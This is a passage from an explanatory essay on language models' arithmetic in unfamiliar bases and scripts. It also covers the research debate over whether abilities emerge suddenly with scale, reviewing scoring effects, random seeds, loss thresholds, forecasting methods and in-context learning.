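Gemma usually kept the decimal digits, and it always did so after the researchers replaced the output of the six heads. It could evidently learn a shift from examples, but not when to apply it.

An overall score can therefore be misleading. A test with many sums of the first kind would make Gemma look fairly good at base 8, although most of its points would come from decimal arithmetic. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out such sums. Ye and colleagues also warn that accuracy can hide a flawed procedure.

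GPT-4 may well have added in base 8 differently from Gemma, which had to answer immediately, without writing out any working, and whose prompt listed sums without saying they were in base 8. The study still shows how a model can partly succeed at a task its training never aimed at, by reusing a mechanism that serves several other tasks.

### Number puzzles in fifteen bases

In one test, newer models seemed to have no trouble with unusual bases. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested four OpenAI models on puzzles in which unknown symbols stood for digits in bases 4 to 9 and 11 to 19. Each base had two versions, one with letters and one with random tokens. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all 30 puzzles, while GPT-4 missed two and GPT-3.5 missed 16.

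This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version had only one simple puzzle per base, and a solver may not have needed to work out the base. In the paper's printed example of this type of puzzle, AB = 51, AC = 57 and DB = 41, and the solver has to find DC. Replacing B with C adds 6, so DC must be 47. This reasoning works in any base because the values on the right are always in decimal. If the base puzzles followed this pattern, as their use of the same four symbols suggests, a model could solve them the same way.

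Bhattacharya and colleagues adapted ten puzzles from linguistics competitions, based on languages that count in fives, sixes, twenties and other units. Their main finding was that the models had more trouble working out which operation to use than with the bases themselves. When the puzzles contained plus and multiplication signs, o1-mini did almost perfectly, but it did much worse when the signs were missing, as in the English "twenty-three", which means 20 + 3.

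### The same sums in other digits

Changing the digits is a cleaner test than changing the base, because the calculation stays the same. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, 1729 is १७२९. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on them.

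When the digits changed but the rest of the prompt stayed in English, average accuracy fell by about 66% to 87%, depending on the model. The models could read most of the scripts, and in a separate test they correctly converted between 77% and 92% of numbers into ordinary digits. They could also do arithmetic in ordinary digits, so a model that converted the numbers before calculating should have lost far less accuracy.

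The models therefore had both skills they needed but often failed to combine them. Some changes to the prompt helped a lot. Replacing the English word for the operation with a word from a language that uses the script improved results, but naming the script made no noticeable difference. The best prompt included a list matching each digit to its ordinary equivalent. PaLM similarly translated better without examples when the prompt named each language in that language.

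Part of the difficulty comes from tokenization. Reddy and colleagues found that models were less accurate with scripts whose digits the tokenizer splits into more tokens. Even after they allowed for this, accuracy was lower with all 15 scripts in their statistical analysis than with ordinary digits. This is stronger evidence that models' arithmetic depends on a familiar form than the base-9 results are, because the calculation was no harder.

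### Longer calculations in base 7

The most detailed recent results on unusual bases come from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*. They gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers from one to ten digits long. Each combination of model, base, operation and length had 50 problems. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem and needed only one right answer per problem.

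In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at every length. Multiplication in base 7 was the hardest, and the models left an average of 40% of problems unsolved after 32 attempts. They left a smaller share unsolved when multiplying in base 10, so the difficulty of multiplication can't fully explain the failures in base 7.

A single attempt could understate what a model was able to do. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the smallest model, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Such a sum has hundreds of possible answers, so the model can't have succeeded by guessing. It could evidently carry in base 7 but often made mistakes. This fits the distinction between competence and performance, which in this case favours the model.

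More attempts did not always help. The same model never solved a base-7 multiplication with numbers of seven or more digits. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model left 6% of three-digit multiplications in base 7 unsolved, but 74% of four-digit ones. The model was probably already unreliable at three digits, which would make the drop less sudden than it looks. If all problems of the same length were equally hard, about 8% of single attempts would have succeeded at three digits and 1% at four.

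One would expect a steep fall from a model that knows the method but makes frequent mistakes. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes 9 one-digit multiplications, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 and leaves more to add up. Some attempts may also have run out of tokens, since the limit was 10,240 and the average attempt at base-7 multiplication used 7,391.

Liu and colleagues explain in their prompt when to carry in base 7, which makes that part of the task easier. Their results therefore show how well models can follow the rule, but not whether the models would have known it without the explanation.

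These models seem to have a general procedure for arithmetic that they can adapt to a new base, but it is reliable mainly in base 10, where they have had the most training. A fully general procedure would be about equally accurate in every base for calculations of the same length. With sixteen examples, GPT-4 was about as accurate on two-digit sums in base 8 as in base 10, but not in base 9. The eight open models still multiplied less accurately in base 7 than in base 10. They all date from 2025, so the strongest current models may have narrowed the gap.

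The gap matters less when the user only needs the answer and the model can run code. In Python, `int("62", 9)` converts 62 from base 9 to the decimal number 56. The model can then do the sum in decimal and convert the result back, much as the agents in the Brainfuck experiments turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

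## Do these abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, at least when researchers count only fully correct answers. Many, but not all, of these jumps become steady improvement under a measure that gives partial credit. In small models, chance also affects whether and when an ability appears, which may explain some of the sudden gains seen when researchers trained only one model of each size.

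GPT-3's three-digit addition is the best-known example of a sudden jump. Ganguli and colleagues report accuracy below 1% in versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% in the version with 13 billion, and 80% in the full model. The prompts for all versions included worked examples. Brown and colleagues report that in the same tests the full model got every two-digit sum right but only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications.

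### Absent in small models, present in large ones

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Scores stay close to chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collects examples from earlier studies, including eight few-shot tasks across five families of models. One of the tasks is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The paper also counts a prompting or training technique as emergent if it helps only models above a certain size. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

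| Ability | Model | Parameters at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering MMLU questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Solving word problems better with written-out reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion |
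| Adding eight-digit numbers better with written-out steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million |

An ability "appears" in this table when the score rises clearly above guessing, which can happen long before the model is good at the task. For example, three-digit addition appears at 13 billion parameters, a size at which GPT-3 still got 92% of the sums wrong.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to improve at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower such thresholds.

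Flat performance across smaller models can mislead researchers about what larger models will do, as the word-meaning task shows. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign they had suggested.

### A jump can come from the scoring

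In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that models often improve gradually and that the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea came from Schaeffer, a graduate student who noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with how people measured it.

Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters, N. The chance p that the model gets a single token right is then

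p = exp(−(c/N)ᵃ)

where c and a are positive constants. This chance rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer is L tokens long and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, the chance of scoring is

pᴸ

Branwen used the same calculation for step-by-step reasoning, with steps in place of tokens. A more lenient test could instead count the wrong tokens, and the expected number is L(1 − p). The table compares the two tests for a five-token answer.

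| Chance of getting each token right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, but its score rises by only 3 percentage points. When p rises by the same amount from 0.5 to 0.8, the model again makes 1.5 fewer mistakes, but its score rises by 30 points, so only the second improvement looks like a breakthrough.

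A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets 0.03% of answers right will usually score zero on a test of 1,000 questions. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so its results don't show how accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between those sizes.

Applying the formula to GPT-3's sums makes the jump much less dramatic. If an answer has three digits and each is equally likely to be right, a score of 1% means about 22% accuracy per digit, 8% means 43%, and 80% means 93%. These figures are rough, because a mistake in carrying can spoil two digits at once and GPT-3 often reads several digits as a single token. The rise from 43% to 93% with 13 times as many parameters is still large, but it follows an earlier rise from 22% to 43%.

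### Scoring the same answers differently

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two examples in each prompt. When they counted only exact answers, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

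They also generated more test questions to detect very low scores. Even the smallest model did better than chance at exact answers. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as pᴸ predicts.

For other models, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Possible jumps in performance appeared under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

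The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics, since the most common metrics would dominate almost any list of results. A stronger test is to change the metric on a task that shows a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA on several multiple-choice tasks, the jumps disappeared. They used the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives each option.

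Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to reconstruct images. In another, a model that got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters seemed to improve abruptly when it got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

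These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that language models may still have emergent abilities. They add that some apparent cases could be due to chance, because BIG-Bench has tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family, and a few would probably show a jump even if no ability appeared suddenly.

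### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei replied to this argument in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some abilities improve smoothly under a different metric, but says that people often care about the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

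This doesn't really contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model's accuracy per digit can rise smoothly while its usefulness as a calculator jumps. The disagreement matters more for forecasting. If a smooth measure underlies every jump, researchers could track it in small models and predict when exact answers will start to appear. Wei agreed that this would be very valuable, but had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do it. His own paper had shown that the loss on the right answer can improve while accuracy is still flat, but that improvement had not been enough to predict the jump.

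Wei also points to tasks where giving partial credit doesn't remove the jump. When models convert words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, the loss has a large kink where it breaks from its earlier trend. Several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit also rise sharply at the same model size as the exact-match score. On some other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. A change of metric seems unlikely to turn that pattern into a steady rise.

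*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's text, including word length and vocabulary, changed suddenly and at the same time during training. This shows that training can reorganise a model abruptly, but not that a particular skill improves suddenly as models get larger.

### Thresholds in the loss

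Size may also be the wrong measure to plot abilities against. A small model trained on a lot of good text can beat a much larger one. For example, Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by their pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on at least 2.5 trillion tokens each. During training, it repeatedly tested each model on 12 sets of English and Chinese tasks. It also trained 28 smaller models on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had seen.

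On eight of the sets, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

The threshold also appeared when models were scored by the probability they gave to the correct option, rather than by whether their answers were right or wrong. On the two sets of exam questions, this probability stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found a jump on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they scored models by probability.

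The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues warn that this need not mean that a model is better at the task. For a question with several options, the score is the sum of

(y − q)²

over all the options, where q is the probability that the model gives to an option and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and is certain of it scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. The second model knows no more of the answers, but it has halved its Brier score by being less confident. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement under this metric could have the same cause.

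Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher pretraining loss and present in models with a lower one. This definition covers the jumps that Wei and colleagues described, because larger models usually have a lower loss. It also explains why a jump can occur at different model sizes in different model families.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to their own models, because the loss also depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it. The four sets amount to exam questions and word problems, each in two languages, so their agreement is less striking than it sounds. For the exam questions, the threshold may partly reflect when a model learns to answer in the multiple-choice format rather than when it learns the facts.

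### The part played by chance

Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive, but training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, determines the model's initial parameters and often the order of its training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their seeds to see how much the seed matters.

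Researchers trained very small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew.

The average over seeds can therefore look smooth although each model either has the ability or lacks it. If a share s of the models succeeds, the average score is

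s × (score of a successful model) + (1 − s) × (score of a failed model)

Suppose successful models score 90% and failed ones 0%. The table shows what happens as the share of successes rises over five model sizes. The last column shows one possible result for a researcher who trains a single model of each size.

| Model size | Share that succeeds | Average score | Most common score | One model of each size |
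|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but no model scores 54%. The researcher in the last column would see a breakthrough between sizes 3 and 4, although the chance of success rose by only 20 points between those sizes. With different luck, the breakthrough would have come at size 1, or the ability would have appeared and then disappeared. Zhao and colleagues found both sudden and nearly straight curves in their results, depending on the random seed.

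The models still fell into two separate groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring method did not create the groups. But their results only partly support the idea of a critical size. Highly successful runs appeared only once models had 3 layers or, in a separate series, 2 attention heads per layer, so a model does need a minimum size, but that minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

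The evidence from real language models is more limited. Training many models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and reset the last attention layer and the output step to random values. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions, continuing the training each time.

When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, the models with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because its models didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. The ability that appeared by chance was therefore mostly the ability to choose an option, which is much simpler than knowing the answer.

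A test of English grammar gives a clearer case. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct one and a simpler one based on word order. New sentences showed which rule each model had learned. Most models with 6 layers got every new sentence right, but some got every one wrong. Models with 3 layers mostly scored around 70%, which suggests they had not fully learned either rule.

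Nobody knows how much chance contributed to GPT-3's ability to add, because OpenAI would have had to train the largest model many times to find out. But the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, which looks more like the result of getting some digits right than of either learning to add or failing to. The scoring explanation therefore seems more convincing for this example.

### What a model learns when it jumps

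In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside a model that produces a sudden gain in ability. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

In one task, the prompt contains a sequence of numbers and then repeats it up to the last number, which the model has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on the seed. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied between seeds.

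Jumps in ability during training can lead to jumps between model sizes. If each model acquires a skill at a random moment, and larger models tend to acquire it sooner, then more of the larger models will have it when training stops. A researcher who tests only finished models will find that only some have the skill.

The gain was abrupt even on a continuous measure. The probability that a model gave to the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, some attention heads stopped spreading their attention fairly evenly over the text. One began attending to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy. The researchers call such patterns sparse because each head uses only a few tokens.

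To test whether these patterns caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from the copy after it, without changing any of the model's parameters. This recovered most of the gain, and changing fewer heads had a smaller effect. They got similar results on three other tasks, including one in which the model must identify which person in a sentence received something.

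The two copies were usually 1,000 training steps apart, so the experiment made the skill appear only slightly earlier. It shows that the attention patterns were the last thing the model needed for the skill, but a much earlier copy might have lacked other things too.

To study why a model would learn such a pattern all at once, the researchers used an artificial task. The model is given 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular original bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that attends to only two of the right bits does no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to reverse the answer. It gets almost no sign of progress until it has found all three, out of 560 possible combinations.

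In training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the model learned which bits determined another part of the answer. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the task almost immediately. Longer inputs made the task much harder. With 32 bits, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on a single bit or on all of them. More attention heads helped, perhaps because each one gives the model a separate chance of finding a useful pattern.

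These results also suggest why loss can fall smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly. A model may learn thousands of small skills at different moments, and averaging over them smooths out the jumps, just as averaging over seeds does. Other researchers had proposed this idea earlier, and Baherwani and colleagues say their findings support it. But they studied simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Nobody has shown that programming ability or exam knowledge appears this way, and such broad abilities probably depend on many patterns at once.

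### Can anyone forecast a jump?

Performance on a task is easiest to forecast once a model has begun to improve at it. Forecasting is much harder while every existing model is still guessing, because flat scores don't show when improvement will start. Snell and colleagues got some information from such models by fine-tuning them on the task. This moved the jump in performance to a higher pretraining loss, which means that weaker models could do the task, and fine-tuning on more examples moved it further.

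They describe a jump with this formula:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the model starts to improve, and A is how fast it improves after that. They then describe how the threshold E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)ᵃ + C

The researchers fine-tuned models on different amounts of data and fitted k, a and C to the results. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt to forecast when a model will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

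The researchers tested the method on four tasks where they already knew that a jump occurred, using saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They made the forecasts from the version with 3 billion parameters and checked them against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in units of loss. They also left out the more advanced copies to test how early a forecast could succeed.

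| Task | Extra training compute needed to reach the jump |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K word problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

This is useful but modest. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 on tasks where smaller models had already begun to improve. They also compared several formulas on the same four tasks and found that the formula above generally worked best, so its accuracy on new tasks could be lower.

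They then tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They forecast that the jump would most likely come at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this on. An error of 0.1 in the loss is not always small, since here the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model was only 0.15 away from the loss at the forecast jump.

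Smooth measures have also become more useful for forecasting since Wei wrote his reply. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment called DataDecide, which used small models to choose between 25 collections of training text. Measures based on the probability of the right answer made results on MMLU, HumanEval and three other benchmarks more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the final model's compute. But predicting which training text will give the better model is easier than predicting when a skill will appear.

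Forecasts of the scores themselves are less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results and found that 39% of tasks scaled reliably. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues forecast a model's loss rather than its skills, relying on the link between loss and capabilities. They fitted their scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The laws held, but small errors grew when the researchers extended the laws to larger models. They therefore recommend small experiments mainly for understanding how a design behaves as it grows, not for predicting exact numbers.

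The results on random seeds suggest a further limit to this approach. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the overall training loss varied smoothly between seeds and formed a single group, while the loss on MMLU questions formed separate groups. Two models can apparently have nearly the same overall loss but differ in whether they can do a particular task, at least when they are close to the point where the ability appears. Du and colleagues were unlikely to notice this because they did not train many copies of the same model with different seeds.

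Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast should give both the probability that a model will acquire an ability and how well it will perform if it does. Estimating that probability requires training a model many times, which is affordable for small models. But developers usually train a very large model only once, so even an accurate forecast of a 70% chance would leave them unsure whether the finished model will have the ability.

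## When does an ability count as genuinely emergent?

Whether an ability counts as emergent depends on the standard, even if one ignores how suddenly the ability appeared. Early translation, GPT-3's programming and addition in base 9 probably all meet the loose standard that nobody designed the training to produce them, but they almost certainly fail the strict standard that the training data contained nothing relevant. Other standards concern how a model performs a task, and researchers have tested few abilities against those.

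*Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023), a critical review of common claims about language models, found that researchers use "emergent" in at least four ways. Some mean a property that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. Others mean nearly the opposite, a property that the model learned from its pretraining data. Still others use Wei and colleagues' size-based definition, or a version of it that stresses sharpness and unpredictability. A more recent paper, *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), calls intelligence emergent if performance approaches a definite limit as data, model size and training steps all grow without bound. By its analysis, GPT-2's design meets this standard but GPT-1's does not.

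Even the phrase "not explicitly trained" is ambiguous, as Google's Bengali claim showed. Rogers and Luccioni write that if it meant only that the developers didn't know what the data contained, training a language model would be "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

### The argument that nothing emerged

Sceptics can put their case in three steps:

1. The training data contained examples of the task.
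2. Learning a task from examples is what machine learning systems ordinarily do.
3. The model therefore learned the ability, and nothing emerged.

Rogers and Luccioni make a similar argument but draw a more cautious conclusion. They know of no evidence that any model has an ability it did not learn from data, and they think it strange to favor the idea that one does without evidence. In one of their examples, ChatGPT could produce plausible but often illegal chess moves, as one would expect of a model trained on many of the game records on the web.

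The training data did contain examples of the best-known early surprises. OpenAI found French in GPT-2's training text and Python in GPT-3's. In Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?*, the computer scientist James Hendler says more generally that the training documents covered much more than anyone had realised. The same article describes a possible counterexample, in which Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making pictures with code. Bubeck took the crudeness of the drawing as a sign that the model had not copied it from the internet. He may well be right, but GPT-4 had probably seen other TikZ drawings and many descriptions of unicorns.

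The disagreement is partly about what counts as an example of the task in the training data. The data lacked examples of most things that models do if only exact copies count, but if anything related counts, it contained examples of nearly everything, and no experiment could show otherwise. Rogers and Luccioni point out that researchers can only check test questions against training text for trivial exact matches, so a newly written question can closely resemble one the model has seen without being detected. They cite a study of three popular question-answering benchmarks in which about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training set.

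They conclude that claims of emergence remain unproven. But the lack of a method also weakens the sceptics' case, because showing that the data explains an ability requires searching the data. The best evidence comes from removing the relevant examples and retraining the model, as Briakou and colleagues did with translations.

### A model that had never seen a computer program

Another approach is to train a model on text that is older than the task. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this with 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. Their main model has 13 billion parameters.

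They gave a series of such models the HumanEval problems, with some randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models solved a few, and larger ones did slightly better, but they remained far behind models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

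Some later documents must have got through the filter on the training text, because the 13-billion-parameter model can give some correct details about the Second World War and the United Nations. A little code could have got through too, though the models' poor scores suggest there wasn't much.

If the training text contained no code, a model can write very simple programs without having read any in training, provided that the prompt shows it what programs look like. This is a small exception to the claim that the training data must contain the task. However, the web-trained models do much better, which supports the sceptics' view that ordinary programming skill comes mostly from code in the data.

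### Is learning from a prompt ordinary?

Besides learning during training, language models can learn from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this is an unusual sense of "learning", because the model's parameters do not change. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that this ability makes language models fundamentally different from all earlier machine learning systems.

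One experiment used an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", which the training text is very unlikely to have contained. After one example that defined it as indulging in frivolity, models could interpret new uses of the phrase. In other studies, models still sorted film reviews correctly when the examples in the prompt swapped the labels "positive" and "negative", or replaced them with "Foo" and "Bar".

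But in-context learning also depends on the training data. Bonial and colleagues cite a finding that models do worse at continuing patterns of random tokens when those tokens were rare in pretraining. Rogers and Luccioni cite results suggesting that the ability develops only when the training sequences are structured like the test sequences.

A sceptic can therefore still say that models learned how to learn from a prompt. But the simple version of the sceptic's argument requires that models learned this from examples of each task they can now pick up from a prompt, and they did not.

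### Are emergent abilities just in-context learning?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Sheng Lu and colleagues asked how much remains of the reported emergent abilities without in-context learning. Many of these abilities had appeared in tests with worked examples in the prompt, or in models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues tried to separate these influences.

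*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes a study that tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. Neither exception is good evidence of reasoning, because Hindu Knowledge relies on memory and Nonsense Word Grammar tests formal knowledge of language.

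Instruction-tuned models could solve a range of tasks without examples, which seems to contradict the theory that in-context learning explains the reported abilities. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models still use in-context learning, but that fine-tuning has taught them to get from an instruction what a base model gets from examples. Bonial and colleagues support this by reporting a significant overlap between the tasks instruction-tuned models solved without examples and those models solved through in-context learning. An ability would then seem to emerge when in-context learning becomes strong enough for the task. Lu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, memory and linguistic skill together explain most of the reported abilities.

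Three members of the team, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, later tested the link between base and instruction-tuned models in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models themselves, so they knew which tasks the fine-tuning had included. How well an instruction-tuned model did on a task without examples in the prompt correlated significantly with how well its base model did with them. They infer that pretraining data limits both kinds of model in similar ways, with some further influence from the fine-tuning data.

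The correlation is consistent with a shared mechanism but doesn't prove one, because both models start from the same pretrained parameters and some tasks are probably easier for any model. A stricter test would be to disable the attention heads that a base model uses to learn from examples, then see whether the instruction-tuned model also fails.

Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made the 2024 results less relevant. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Such scores show that the older models are a poor guide to what is now possible, but not how the newer models find their answers. Developers also trained many of the newer models specifically to reason.

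A more basic objection is that Lu and colleagues explain the abilities without showing that they are absent. It is reasonable to include a few examples in a test prompt, so a model that succeeds only with examples still has the capability. Their explanation also leaves in-context learning itself as a surprise, since pretraining did not directly target it either. Berti and colleagues list "emergent abilities are in-context learning" among the definitions in use, so the same finding can count as a reason to reject emergence or as a description of it.

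In Bonial and colleagues' version of the theory, a model extrapolates from its training data and the prompt selects the relevant part. They say this account would be incomplete if a model could still apply its knowledge to new problems after the prompt was changed to rule out help from the training data. They take GPT-4's errors in base 9 as support for the account. Researchers can make such help less likely, but it is hard to see how they could rule it out for a model whose training data is secret. The theory also covers only models that work with text alone, so the agents that wrote Brainfuck with Python would not refute it.

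### More combinations than any training set can hold

A model could also do something new by combining skills that it learned separately. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that this must happen if models are good at combinations in general, because no training set could contain more than a fraction of them. With 1,000 basic skills, the number of ways to choose five is

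(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token for every 27 of these five-skill sets. A passage that uses ten skills covers 252 sets. But even if every 100 tokens of the training text had used ten skills and no set had ever recurred, the text would have covered only about 9% of the sets.

The theory starts from the scaling laws, in which some loss always remains because people can continue a text in many ways. The rest, called the excess loss, reflects the model's errors. For example, in "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," human readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a 50% chance has an excess loss of log 2 when asked who feared violence. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, a model with ten times the parameters and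 ten times the data has about half the excess loss.

This helps a model combine skills for the same reason that easier steps help it solve long problems. If a model rarely misapplies a skill, halving that error rate lets it use twice as many skills with about the same overall risk of a mistake. The actual proof uses random graphs that link skills to pieces of text, but it similarly shows that the number of skills a model can combine roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in scale.

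The theory depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, although real writers choose skills that suit their subject. It also assumes that multiple-choice questions about a text can capture nearly all of a model's excess loss. The theory explains how the ability to combine skills could follow from ordinary training, but researchers have to test real models to find out whether they have it.

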